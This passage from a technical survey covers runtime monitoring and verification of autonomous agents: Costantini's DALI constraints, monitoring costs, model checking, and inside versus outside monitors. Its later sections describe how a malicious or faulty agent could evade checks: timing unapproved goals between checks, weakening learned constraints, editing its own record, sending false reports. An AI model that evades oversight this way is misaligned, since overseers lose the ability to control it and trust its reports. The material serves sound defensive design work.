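Thati and Roşu (2003), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the equation to time windows. Let $I$ be the range of permitted ages and $\tau_i$ the time of event $i$. Then

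$$V_i^{I}=(0\in I\wedge\psi_i)\ \vee\ \big(\varphi_i\wedge V_{i-1}^{I'}\big), \qquad I'=I-(\tau_i-\tau_{i-1})$$

where ages below zero are dropped. At 10:06, the monitor needs to know whether there is a valid authorisation from the last ten minutes. The previous event was two minutes earlier, so the equation requires the answer for an eight-minute window at 10:04. But at 10:04 the monitor couldn't know when the next event would come. It therefore has to keep an answer for every window from zero to ten minutes, which takes 11 bits if time advances in whole minutes and 601 if it advances in seconds.

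For constraints that refer only to the past, Thati and Roşu prove that their algorithm needs memory proportional to the size of the formula plus the sum of its time limits, regardless of the length of the run. Without time limits, the memory depends only on the size of the formula.

For some rules, the monitor can store a single time instead of a history of events. For the cabinet, this is the time of the latest authorisation that nobody has revoked. But to check whether something happened *exactly* ten minutes ago, the monitor must remember which of the last ten minutes contained the event. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns, so it needs at least ten bits.

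Constraints on the future can take much more memory to check. In Thati and Roşu's general algorithm, memory use grows exponentially with the size of the formula and its time limits, and they prove that for some formulas no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. Costantini keeps her constraints simpler by banning nested interval operators. To check that a notice arrives by 10:25, for example, the agent needs to store only the deadline and whether the notice has arrived.

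### Costantini's estimate of the cost

Costantini's own checks don't use these step-by-step updates. The agent goes through its constraints at each test and evaluates each one afresh. In the 2024 paper she estimates the time this takes, assuming that the agent tests all constraints together and that each has patterns of past, expected and breaking events:

$$O\big(f\cdot m+f\cdot(\textit{if\_eval}+\textit{max\_eval}+\textit{if\_viol\_or\_broken})\big)$$

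| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | the number of constraints |
| $m$ | the time to fetch one constraint from the computer's memory |
| $\textit{if\_eval}$ | the time to decide whether a constraint applies now, from its time interval and its pattern of past events |
| $\textit{max\_eval}$ | the longest time to look up a constraint's values and test its condition |
| $\textit{if\_viol\_or\_broken}$ | the longest time to compare the expected and breaking events with the record |

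Any repairs take additional time. Costantini considers the overhead relatively low because the agent only has to test conditions periodically and needs no general program for reasoning in temporal logic. She still advises designers to keep the number of constraints small and to match the checking interval to how fast the environment changes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has 20 constraints and that the four times are 0.1, 1, 2 and 1 milliseconds. A full check then takes $20\times4.1=82$ milliseconds. Running it every ten minutes takes about 0.01% of the agent's time, while running it every second takes about 8%. A single pause can also be too long even when the average is low. An agent that must respond to messages within 50 milliseconds can't pause for 82 milliseconds, even once an hour. Testing the constraints at different moments would shorten the longest pause to about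 4 milliseconds without changing the total time.

The estimate does not include the length of the record, but two of its terms involve comparing patterns with the record. If the agent searches the record from beginning to end, these comparisons take longer as the record grows. With a record a hundred times as long, the two 1-millisecond comparisons would take 100 milliseconds each, and the full check about four seconds. An agent that runs for months would therefore need to index its past events, regularly delete old ones, or use the stepwise updates of Havelund and Roşu.

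### The queue experiment

Costantini also offers an experiment in the 2024 paper as evidence that the constraints don't slow an agent down. In it, an agent manages a queue of customer requests and serves the oldest first. The constraint is that the queue must never contain the same request twice, so that nobody can get ahead by repeating a request that is still waiting.

Costantini found no competing method to test against, so she compared two versions of the queue program. One is in plain Prolog and keeps the queue as a list. The other is in DALI and keeps no list, because the agent's record of past actions already contains every addition. Each run adds a chosen number of random items, up to 500, and then removes the same number. The tests ran in SICStus Prolog 4.6 on a Microsoft Surface Pro 7 with an Intel i7-1065G7 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

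For small numbers of items, the DALI and plain Prolog versions took about the same time, with Prolog slightly ahead. As the number grew, DALI became faster than Prolog and its lead increased. Costantini concludes that the new constructs have acceptable overhead and even make programs more efficient.

The experiment doesn't support the claim that the overhead of checking is acceptable, because both versions check for duplicates. Measuring that overhead would require running the same program without the check. The experiment also leaves out the checking interval, since plain Prolog has no simple way to provide one. In the DALI listing, the program searches past actions for the new item just before adding it. This check is an ordinary condition inside the program, and the listing contains no NEVER constraint. The timings therefore provide little evidence about constraints that an agent tests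 periodically.

The small range of items is another weakness. The program draws each item from at most 300 values, but in the largest runs it makes 500 draws before removing anything. If it skips duplicates, as Costantini describes for the Prolog version, the queue will contain at most 300 items, and about 243 on average, so the size of the run overstates the length of the queue. Roughly half of the 500 removals then find an empty queue.

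Differences between the programs could also explain DALI's lead. The Prolog listing copies the whole list at every addition, while DALI adds one entry. The Prolog listing also prints the whole queue after each step, which takes longer as the queue grows, and the DALI listing doesn't. The DALI listing has no rule for handling duplicates. Under the normal rules of Prolog, the run would fail at the first duplicate, which almost always comes within the first 50 draws. DALI's interpreter may handle duplicates differently, but if it doesn't, the DALI version did far less work in the long runs. A fairer comparison would store single entries in both versions, turn off printing and confirm that both finish the same additions and removals.

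### Overhead compared with a run without checks

In tests on other kinds of software, the slowdown from monitoring depends heavily on how often events occur. *Interactive Runtime Verification* (2017) used a test program that only called an empty function at set intervals. Monitoring doubled the program's running time when calls were 0.5 milliseconds apart, but added less than 20% when they were 3 milliseconds or more apart and less than 5% at 10 milliseconds or more. These figures are consistent with a fixed delay of about half a millisecond per event. With that delay, an agent that records one event per second would spend about 0.05% of its time on monitoring.

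Creating events for the monitor also takes time. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) reports tests on the desktop version of the messaging program Signal. Preparing a message for sending took 2.76 milliseconds on average, and the code that produces the events added 0.30 milliseconds, or 11%. In another test, sending or receiving 900 messages produced 15,724 events, including those from starting up.

Checking slows a program less when the program seldom consults its record. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) describes programs that keep a growing record of security events but check it only when they change how secret a piece of data is. The median running time rose by 14% in one case study (from 0.029 to 0.033 milliseconds) and by 0.7% in another (from 5.694 to 5.736 milliseconds).

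Checking many rules at once can slow a program far more. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) reports on monitoring 73 rules in more than 1,400 Python projects. With one of the four monitoring algorithms, the projects' own tests took on average 34 times as long as without monitoring, and in the worst case 5,500 times. All but one pair of algorithms differed significantly in speed on the same rules, so the number of rules alone doesn't determine the slowdown.

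None of these programs is a logic-based agent like Costantini's. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that, in agents built on language models, a monitor that does no real checking adds about a millisecond to a minimal step.

If monitoring takes too much time, a designer can limit it to a fixed share of the running time. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) discusses tools that switch the monitor off to stay within such a limit, which can leave its verdicts uncertain. In the paper's example, the rule is that every event $a$ must eventually be followed by an event $c$, and the run is $a\,b\,b\,c\,a\,d\,b\,c$. The run satisfies the rule, but if the monitor is off during the last event, the second $a$ appears not to have been followed by a $c$ yet.

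An overloaded agent should cut back on testing before it cuts back on recording. If it can keep recording events while it postpones the tests, it can still run them later using the record.

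## Why checking once before deployment is not enough, and what it still does better

If designers could prove in advance that an agent will never violate its constraints, the agent would have little need to check itself while it runs. Costantini and her co-authors argue that for many agents nobody can give such a proof. Their argument holds for some agents and properties but not others, and a proof can also settle questions that no monitor can.

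### Three ways to check an agent in advance

In *model checking*, the designer supplies a model of the system with a finite number of states and a property in temporal logic. The model checker automatically explores every reachable state and either confirms the property or returns a *counterexample*, a run that violates it. For agents, the property can be about beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

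*Theorem proving* derives a property from logical formulas that describe all possible executions of the agent. It can handle infinitely many states, but a person often has to guide the proof. Costantini and others used a formal description of the DALI language to prove that its interpreter follows the language's definition. Designers can build on this result to prove properties of particular DALI agents.

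In *scenario testing*, designers run the agent in situations they have prepared and observe what it does.

### The argument from the number of event orders

In 2010, Costantini and colleagues based their case for runtime checking on four premises:

- An agent's behaviour depends on which events it perceives and in what order.
- Nobody can foresee the order, and there are too many possible orders to try them all.
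- Once an agent has learned new rules, it is no longer the agent that its designers checked.
- Test scenarios never cover every situation.

The order of events matters for many constraints. In the medicine cabinet rule, for example, a revocation counts only if it comes after the authorisation.

The number of possible event sequences also grows quickly with their length. With ten types of event, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty events. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

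However, model checkers explore states instead of listing sequences, and many sequences lead to the same state. Suppose that the agent's behaviour depends only on the order in which the ten types of event last occurred. This would be the case if each new event replaced the previous one of its type in the record and the agent ignored exact times. A state is then an ordered list of some or all of the ten types, without repetition. The number of such lists is

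$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\frac{10!}{(10-k)!}=9{,}864{,}101$$

By visiting fewer than ten million states, a model checker covers all $10^{20}$ sequences, and all longer ones too.

Model checking works only if the agent's state does not include its whole record. In the 2010 definition it does, and the record grows with every event, so no state ever recurs and there are as many states as sequences of events. To model-check such an agent, the designer has to replace the record with a summary that contains everything the program and the constraints use. For the cabinet rule without its time limit, a one-bit summary is enough.

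The number of states can still become too large. With twenty types of event instead of ten, the same formula gives about $6.6\times10^{18}$ states. This rapid growth is called *state explosion*, and it is the main obstacle for agents that have to track many independent things.

One way designers can reduce the problem is to leave irrelevant events out of the model. Costantini and colleagues observe that many combinations of events have no bearing on the property being checked. They use this to argue for runtime checking, but it is equally a reason to make the model smaller.

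The other is *symbolic* model checking, which handles whole sets of states at once. For example, the formula "the door is closed" may describe half the states in a model, however many there are. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) found symbolic model checking significantly faster than a version that stores each state separately.

### A proof for sequences of any length

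A designer can prove some properties by induction, without a search. An *invariant* is one such property: it holds at the start, and no event can make it false. Costantini and colleagues illustrate runtime constraints with a limit on the agent's stock. That limit is an invariant if a guard blocks every consumption that would take the stock below the threshold.

Let $V_i$ be the stock after $i$ events and $th$ the threshold, and suppose that $V_0\ge th$. If $V_i\ge th$, then

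$$V_{i+1}=\begin{cases}V_i-Q\ \ge\ th & \text{if the agent consumes } Q \text{, because of the guard}\\ V_i+s\ \ge\ th & \text{if a supply } s\ge 0 \text{ arrives}\\ V_i\ \ge\ th & \text{after any other event}\end{cases}$$

The stock therefore never falls below the threshold, whatever the order or number of events. The proof even covers types of event that nobody has thought of, as long as they don't change the stock.

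The proof shows that the guard's one test before each consumption is enough, and that testing the stock every ten minutes adds nothing. Runtime checking is still necessary, because the guard is itself a runtime check. The proof also assumes that every consumption goes through the guard, that the agent reads the stock correctly, and that nobody else takes from it.

### What model checking costs

In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) measured how much computation it takes to model-check an agent program that controls three warehouse robots. The robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station and must not collide. *PROSKILL* (2024) reports on a larger robot program. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) checked rules for coordinating several language-model agents that exchange messages and share resources.

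| What the model describes | Source | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| three robots, one delivery each | Yang and Holvoet | 1,799 | 92 seconds |
| three robots, three deliveries each | Yang and Holvoet | 45,743 | 7 hours 21 minutes |
| a robot's skill program | *PROSKILL* | about 1.5 billion (groups of states) | 112 hours 17 minutes to build |
| seven language-model agents writing a survey | Xia and colleagues | 7.7 million | 45 seconds |

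For the warehouse robots, the number of states grew by a factor of 25 and the time by a factor of almost 290. Generating the model from the agent program took nearly 95% of the longer time, and the search took only 24 minutes. The survey model has far more states but took less than a minute, partly because it contains only the coordination between agents and not how each agent decides what to do. The computers also differed, so the times aren't directly comparable.

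Yang and Holvoet also tried a quicker method, checking each robot alone with its three deliveries and then all three together with one delivery each, in all eight combinations. This took 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Any error it finds is a real error in the full program, but finding none doesn't prove the full program is correct.

Costantini and colleagues also objected in 2010 that developers mostly check an abstract model of an agent, which may differ from the agent itself. The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by checking the code that the agent will run, but it is slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a 2012 comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to check a property that another model checker, SPIN, checked in 65 seconds. Yang and Holvoet instead translate the agent program automatically and prove that the translation behaves the same way. Both methods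 are applied before deployment, so they don't slow the agent down.

### Agents that learn

According to Costantini and colleagues, model checking involves rewriting the agent in another language, which nobody can repeat every time the agent learns a fact or rule. Automatic translation removes much of that difficulty, but each new check still takes time. The warehouse robots could keep using their old rules during a seven-hour check if they received a new rule once a week, but not if their rules changed every few minutes.

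A model can be checked often if it is small. Xia and colleagues had a language model write the coordination rules for 48 tasks and repair them whenever the model checker found an error. The rules for 30 tasks passed the first check, and the other 18 needed between one and four repairs, each followed by a new check. The final check took less than a minute for every task.

Learning a fact often requires no new check. In Yang and Holvoet's models, a state consists of the agents' beliefs and current goals. When a robot learns that a location is free, it enters another state that the model checker has already explored. A new check is necessary only if the robot learns a new rule, or a fact about something outside the model, such as a fourth robot.

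Some proofs remain valid even when the agent's rules change. The proof about the stock doesn't depend on why the agent consumes anything, so the limit still holds if the interpreter applies the guard to every consumption, including any triggered by a learned rule. A designer who lets the agent learn rules for checking itself must prevent it from changing the guard, or the proof no longer applies.

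Costantini adds in the 2024 paper that advance checking is insufficient for open systems, where agents join and leave freely. This too depends on the property. A designer can assume that the other agents may send any message at any time. If the property holds under that assumption, it holds no matter who joins. The stock limit does, as long as only one agent can draw on the stock. But this kind of proof can't show that a customer will receive a reply within an hour if the reply has to come from an agent that may leave.

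### Tests and clean runs

The premise that testing is incomplete is correct. As Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Combine Model Checking and Runtime Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, put it, tests can detect errors but can't establish their absence. Suppose that an error occurs in one run out of 1,000, independently of other runs. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

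But the same calculation applies to runtime checking, which also covers only the runs that take place. If each day counts as one run, an agent with this error has a 37% chance of working for 1,000 days without a violation. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about the next day. It is weaker still if the agent learns, because most of the record may come from an earlier version of the agent. Learning also weakens the evidence from advance checks.

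Runtime checking covers the run in which an error would do harm, and the agent may be able to repair the damage. Ferrando and Malvone also note that a monitor avoids state explosion because it doesn't have to generate the runs it checks.

But for some errors, a warning during the run comes too late. Xia and colleagues found a recurring fault in which a coordinating agent stopped after a fixed number of messages. If another agent's tool call failed, that agent sent its message again, but the coordinator had already stopped. This caused a deadlock, in which no agent could continue. A monitor with a timer could report the deadlock once the agents were stuck, whereas the model checker found the exact steps leading to it before any agent ran. The language model then used those steps to correct the rules.

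The model checker in the *PROSKILL* project showed that the robot's main skill could exceed its time limit because it might wait indefinitely for a valid position reading. Tests would reveal this only if the reading arrived late enough during a test.

A proof can also give verdicts that a monitor never reaches on an endless run, such as that a bad state will never occur, or that a good state must eventually occur even without a deadline. Other properties concern what an agent could do. For example, "The robot can always get back to its charging station" may be false even if the robot gets back every time, because it may never have entered the one corridor it couldn't return from. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli check properties of this kind for groups, such as whether some agents can reach a goal whatever the others do.

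Costantini writes that neither kind of checking examines all possible behaviours, only those the designer has specified. This is true in that both test only the properties somebody wrote down, but for those properties a model checker examines every run of the model, while a monitor examines one run of the real agent.

### Proving the monitor correct

Ferrando and Malvone cite a 2014 position paper by Hinrichs and others, which advises readers to "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest". Model checking can also support runtime verification directly by checking the monitor, which is itself a program and may contain mistakes. A monitor is usually much smaller than the agent, so it is easier to prove correct. For example, the monitor for the hospital's alarm rule needs only three states and a timer.

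The proof has to cover how events reach the monitor. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that programs usually receive input through a library, which may change its format. Suppose a thermometer reports in Fahrenheit and the library converts the reading to Celsius. A monitor that applies a Celsius limit to the original reading would raise false alarms, although its logic is correct. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore verify before deployment that an alarm corresponds to a real violation.

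### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A proof about an agent usually depends on assumptions about its surroundings, which may turn out to be false after deployment. For instance, the proof that the door agent's record is correct assumes that nobody else touches the door. A monitor can check such assumptions while the agent runs.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) combined model checking before deployment with monitoring at run time in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*. They give the model checker a simplified description of the environment, then generate a monitor that checks this description against what happens in the running system. They applied the method to a car's cruise control and a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

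The method can also help with learned components that nobody can feasibly verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a system with two parts. $M_1$ is the part that designers can analyse, and $M_2$ contains the sensors and a neural network that interprets their data. Let $\langle A,M,P\rangle$ mean that component $M$ ensures property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds. Then

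$$\langle A,M_1,P\rangle\ \text{ and }\ \langle \text{true},M_2,A\rangle\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the whole system satisfies } P$$

An algorithm finds the weakest assumption $A$ about the network's outputs under which $M_1$ ensures $P$. Proving that the network always satisfies $A$ is infeasible, so a monitor checks its outputs against $A$ at runtime.

When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the agent may not yet have violated anything. If a visitor opens the door, a sensor can detect this immediately, long before the door has been open for the forbidden fifteen minutes, so the agent has time to respond. It helps to know which assumption failed, and the monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) returns a list of the violated ones. Since the agent may still behave acceptably when an assumption fails, a designer should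 also keep the constraint on the door itself.

It may be impossible to monitor every assumption behind a verification guarantee. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes how hard it is to build one monitor for the exact and complete set of assumptions, and proposes separating out the parts that monitors can check. The guarantee still depends on the parts they can't check.

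The proofs by Xia and colleagues assume that each agent follows its steps in the right order. In their experiments, the agents receive these steps as written instructions at runtime. A monitor rejects messages and uses of shared resources that the design doesn't allow, but it doesn't check the order of the steps, so the assumption goes unmonitored.

In 270 runs on 15 tasks, all with this monitor, agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with unverified rules and 14.1% with verified ones. In a separate comparison on all 48 tasks, all with verified rules, agents got stuck in 21.1% of runs without the check against the design and 8.8% with it. Verification and monitoring each reduced the failures, but neither eliminated them. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained in the second comparison's monitored runs to agents taking steps out of order, and suggest extending the monitor to track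 each agent's place in the sequence.

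## Whether the agent or an outside monitor should do the checking

In Costantini's design, the monitor is part of the agent. Xia and colleagues used a separate program that can reject the agents' messages. Where a monitor runs determines what it can observe and which of the agent's faults affect its verdicts.

### Checking goals from inside the agent

Constraints in Costantini's language can refer to the agent's goals and plans as well as its actions, so the agent can find some errors before it has done anything. She considers this especially important for agents that learn. Citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she warns that such an agent may form goals that conflict with the principles its designer meant to build in. Her constraint against this is

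$$\text{ALWAYS}\ \ \text{goal}(G),\ \text{not designer\_specified}(G)\ \text{OR}\ \text{not user\_approved}(G)\ \div\ \text{drop}(G)$$

where $\div$ separates the condition from the repair. Suppose a hospital agent learns that medicines sometimes run out and forms the goal of stockpiling them. Somebody watching from outside would notice only when the agent placed an order, but the agent can find the goal in its own memory and drop it first.

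ALWAYS in this constraint should be NEVER, as in the robot's recharging rule; otherwise the agent would drop approved goals and keep the others. The table is based on this correction. The OR is also doubtful, because it removes any goal that lacks even one of the two approvals. One sentence of her explanation fits that reading, but the next suggests that one approval is enough.

| Goal | Designer specified it? | User approved it? | With OR | With AND |
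|---|---|---|---|---|
| notify the pharmacist of alarms | yes | yes | keep | keep |
| keep the cabinet locked at night | yes | no | drop | keep |
| remind a nurse about a meeting | no | yes | drop | keep |
| stockpile medicines | no | no | drop | drop |

With OR, users have to approve every goal the designer built in and can't add their own, while a single careless user can approve the stockpiling with AND.

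Both versions have trouble with subgoals. To notify the pharmacist, the agent must first find a telephone number, and probably nobody has approved finding one as a goal. If subgoals inherit approval from the main goal, the agent can continue working, but it might also decide to switch off the alarm so that it has nothing to report. The designer therefore needs separate constraints on how the agent may pursue an approved goal.

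At the default checking interval, the agent could pursue a bad goal for up to ten minutes. A solve_not rule can avoid this delay by testing a goal when the agent first attempts it. Dropping a goal later doesn't cancel orders that the agent has already sent.

Self-checking also lets an agent repair itself immediately. Besides dropping a goal, Costantini's agent can replace a faulty software component with an alternative, or revise the module it uses to judge whether a goal is still possible. An outside monitor could make these repairs only if it had permission to change the agent's program.

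An outside monitor can also read an agent's goals. Herd, Miles and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces*, describe MDL, a language by Dastani and Meyer for testing programs that explicitly represent their beliefs, desires and intentions. Its debugging procedure can test temporal properties of these programs, but its only verdicts are true and false, so it counts a property that isn't yet satisfied as false. According to Herd and colleagues, it also seems to recheck the whole run after every new state.

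### Why a separate monitor can be more reliable

A self-checking agent tests its behaviour with the same interpreter, record and sensors that produced it. If one of these is faulty, the check may be wrong in the same way. A separate monitor can avoid these shared faults, but only if it has its own source of information.

Suppose that a self-check and an outside monitor each miss 10% of violations, independently of each other. Both then miss only 1%. Now suppose that they also share a thermometer, which hides 5% of violations from both. If $s$ is the share hidden by the common fault, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the remaining violations that each misses, the chance that both miss a violation is

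$$s+(1-s)\,ab=0.05+0.95\times0.01\approx 0.06$$

The shared thermometer makes a miss about six times as likely, even though the two checks run on different computers.

A separate monitor also protects the constraints from the agent, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to edit or stop the monitor. If both run under the same administrator account, the separation offers little protection.

Developers may also have practical reasons to prefer a separate monitor. Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, acknowledge that each of their agents could check its own conversations. They prefer to use a monitor so that each agent's program contains only plans for its own task, which makes the program easier to write and maintain.

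### Trace expressions

A *trace expression* describes all the sequences of events that a system may produce. Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017), in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, use these operators, among others:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | no further events |
| $a:\tau$ | event $a$, then any sequence that $\tau$ permits |
| $\tau_1\vee\tau_2$ | a sequence that either expression permits |
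| $\tau_1\mid\tau_2$ | one sequence from each, with their events mixed in any way that keeps the order within each |

An expression can contain itself, so it can describe a run of any length. For a simplified medicine cabinet, where each authorisation is good for one opening, a designer could write

$$\tau=\text{authorise}:\big((\text{open}:\tau)\vee(\text{revoke}:\tau)\big)$$

The monitor stores the part of the expression that has yet to be matched. When an event arrives, the monitor checks whether this remainder permits the event, and then moves past it.

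| Event | Permitted at this point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| authorise | authorise | permitted |
| revoke | open or revoke | permitted |
| open | authorise | violated |

Costantini, who treats trace expressions as the main alternative to her own method, reports that checking time is usually proportional to the length of the run. The operators above describe the order of events but not clock time, so a monitor can't use them to check a five-minute deadline. It can still detect a missing action if a later event arrives in its place, or if the run ends while the expression still requires an event. Monitoring of action sequences is now also used for language models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored limited internal use of a long-running model after adding such monitoring.

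Developers can attach a *sniffer*, a component that reads the messages between agents without interfering with them. One monitor can then check all the agents, but it may become a bottleneck in a large system. Ferrando and colleagues therefore studied when several monitors can share the work.

In their example, Alice and Carol are writing a conference paper with Bob and their supervisor, Dave. If the experiments go well, Alice asks Dave for a meeting; otherwise Carol asks Bob. Exactly one of these messages should occur:

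$$(\text{Alice asks Dave}:\varepsilon)\ \vee\ (\text{Carol asks Bob}:\varepsilon)$$

If both messages occur, a monitor that watches only Alice finds nothing wrong, because she was allowed to write to Dave. Nor do monitors that watch only Bob, Carol or Dave. At least one monitor has to observe both messages, so it must watch a participant in each, such as Alice and Carol, or Bob and Dave. Ferrando and colleagues' algorithm, DecAMon, works out such groups from the trace expression. If the groups are right, the separate monitors find exactly the violations that one central monitor would.

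Self-checking has the same limit, because even if all four agents check themselves perfectly, none can detect this violation from its own messages. Alice would have to learn from Carol or Bob that Carol had also asked for a meeting, and would then depend on their honesty.

### RV4JaCa

RV4JaCa adds an outside monitor to JaCaMo, a framework for programming groups of agents. It works as follows:

1. A sniffer observes every message between agents.
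2. Another component converts the message into a standard data format, with its sender, receiver, type and content, and sends it to the monitor.
3. The monitor compares the message with properties written in RML, a language that developed from trace expressions.
4. If there is a violation, RV4JaCa can add this fact to the beliefs of a special Monitor agent, which warns the agents involved.

Engelmann and colleagues tried this on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A staff member talks to a chatbot, and software agents check the proposed allocation or suggest a better one. One property requires a user who asks for a check of a plan and receives a result to respond to it, for example by accepting or declining the allocation, before changing the subject. An agent could hardly enforce this by checking only itself, because the property concerns the user's behaviour.

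The other property uses variables so that it applies to any pair of agents. If $x$ asks $y$ something, the next message must be an answer from $y$ to $x$. Taken literally, this is too strict for a group. If the user asks the assistant whether a plan is valid, and the assistant first has to ask the agent that validates plans, the assistant's question violates the property. The designer would have to check each conversation separately or allow one question inside another.

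The monitor receives only messages, so it couldn't detect the stockpiling goal until the agent mentioned it to somebody. Engelmann and colleagues leave checks on the agents' "state of mind" for future work. The warning also comes after the message, and the agents decide how to recover. Engelmann and colleagues demonstrate the method but don't measure how many violations it finds or misses.

### Expectations in SCIFF and the Reactive Event Calculus

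SCIFF, a system by Marco Alberti and others, derives *expectations* from observed events. A positive expectation is that an event should happen, and a negative one that it should not. The hospital's alarm rule, without cancellations, would look like this:

$$\mathbf{H}(\text{alarm},T)\ \rightarrow\ \mathbf{E}(\text{notify},T')\ \wedge\ T<T'\le T+5$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ marks an event that has happened and $\mathbf{E}$ one that should happen. When an alarm occurs, the monitor adds an expectation of a notice and then looks for a matching event. Expectations can also concern the past. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) gives the example that if one agent sends another a price quote, a request for it should have come first.

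Costantini compares SCIFF's positive and negative expectations with the expected and breaking events in her own expressions, but they work differently. In SCIFF, a violation occurs when an expected event doesn't happen or when an event happens against a negative expectation. In Costantini's expressions, expected events leave the requirement unchanged and breaking events cancel it. Translating one notation directly into the other would therefore give wrong verdicts.

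SCIFF uses *abduction*, which means forming hypotheses that would explain the observed facts. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) applies it to records with missing events. If the record contains a quote but no request, the monitor can hypothesise that the request occurred but went unrecorded, provided this is consistent with the other constraints. The result is weaker than an ordinary "satisfied" because it shows only that the agent *may* have complied. If the monitor accepted every such explanation, no agent would ever appear to have skipped the request.

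The Reactive Event Calculus grew out of SCIFF and the event calculus that Kowalski and Sergot proposed in 1986 (Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, 2012, *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*). In the hospital, an authorisation at 10:00 starts a period in which the agent may open the cabinet. When a revocation arrives at 10:04, the monitor changes its result from "permitted from 10:00 onwards" to "permitted from 10:00 to 10:04".

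Chesani, Mello and colleagues, in *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, used this approach to track commitments between agents, such as a seller's promise to deliver. They claim that it gives "provably sound and irrevocable answers". The revision at 10:04 is compatible with this claim because it changes only the monitor's projection into the future, not its verdict on an opening at 10:03. But answers can be irrevocable only if no event reaches the monitor after it has judged a later one. If the revocation had happened at 10:02 and reached the monitor at 10:04, the verdict on the 10:03 opening would be wrong.

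Costantini objects to both systems mainly because a third party does the checking at runtime. Her constraints are meant to express properties of the agent itself, while SCIFF compares only the agent's observable behaviour with expectations.

### When the agent or its check is at fault

In 2010, Costantini and colleagues limited their method to a single agent "that we assume not to be malicious". This assumption excludes an agent that deliberately evades its checks, but faults can also cause an honest agent to bypass them.

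A monitor with its own door sensor can detect a visitor whom the door agent missed. A sniffer can't, because it sees only messages and nobody sent one. An outside monitor can also miss events that the agent knows about, such as a telephone call to the pharmacist.

An agent's check can pass when its perceptions are wrong. Suppose the office thermometer reads two degrees too high. If the agent keeps the reading between 19 and 21 degrees, it satisfies the constraint while the room is at 17 to 19. A second thermometer would reveal a discrepancy but not which of the two is wrong. A third would usually be enough to identify the faulty one.

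**Changed constraints.** Costantini wants learned rules to be able to block built-in behaviour, for instance when it would be unethical in a particular situation. But an agent that can change its checks can also weaken them by mistake, even if it can only add rules and not delete them. Prolog treats several rules for the same thing as alternatives, so an action passes if any of its solve rules succeeds. A second solve rule for opening the cabinet could permit an opening that the first would refuse. New solve_not rules can only restrict actions, so a designer could let the agent learn these freely and require a person's approval for new solve rules. Even then, a new solve_not rule could wrongly block a required action.

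If the agent's interpreter gets stuck in a loop, its self-checks may stop. Nobody would then receive a report of a violation, just as when the agent behaves well. To reveal the failure, the agent can send a signal after every completed check, and a separate program can raise an alarm if no signal arrives in time. A signal doesn't prove that the check works, so a designer could occasionally test it on a copy of the record that contains a known violation. An outside monitor needs the same precautions, and the designer also has to decide whether the agent should stop or carry on when the monitor is unavailable.

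A malicious agent could cause any of these failures on purpose. It could also learn how often it is checked, adopt an unapproved goal just after one check and hide it before the next. An outside monitor is harder to tamper with, but in RV4JaCa the Monitor agent only sends a warning, which a malicious agent can ignore. To prevent an unauthorised opening, the monitor would have to control the cabinet's lock. Even then, it could not stop an agent that pursues a harmful goal using only permitted actions.

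### Who writes the record

An outside monitor adds little if it relies on the agent's own account of events. How strong an entry is as evidence depends on who wrote it and what they observed. The table compares four possible entries about the medicine cabinet.

| Source of the entry | What a correct entry establishes |
|---|---|
| a sensor on the cabinet door | the door opened |
| the interpreter, when it carries out the action | the agent gave the command to open |
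| a sniffer that captures the message "I opened the cabinet" | the agent sent this message |
| a note that the agent wrote about itself | the agent wrote the note |

The sniffer's entry is reliable evidence that a message was sent, but what the message says may be false. If the agent tells a nurse "I have notified the pharmacist" without having done so, the sniffer accurately records a false claim. The monitor should therefore look for the message to the pharmacist, not the agent's report of it. The same distinction applies to language-model agents, since the program that carries out their tool calls can log those calls independently of what the model writes.

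DALI's interpreter records an agent's actions automatically, so a programmer can't forget to log them. But Prolog has commands that add and delete stored facts, and Costantini's queue program uses them to change its queue. If an agent's own rules can use these commands on past events, its record is no more reliable than a self-report. A designer should let only the interpreter change past events, or store a copy of the record elsewhere.

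Goals are harder to record independently. In DALI, programmers currently write the code that adopts or drops a goal. If some of that code pursues an aim without declaring it as a goal, the unapproved-goal constraint has nothing to test.

### Monitoring all expectations or a few constraints

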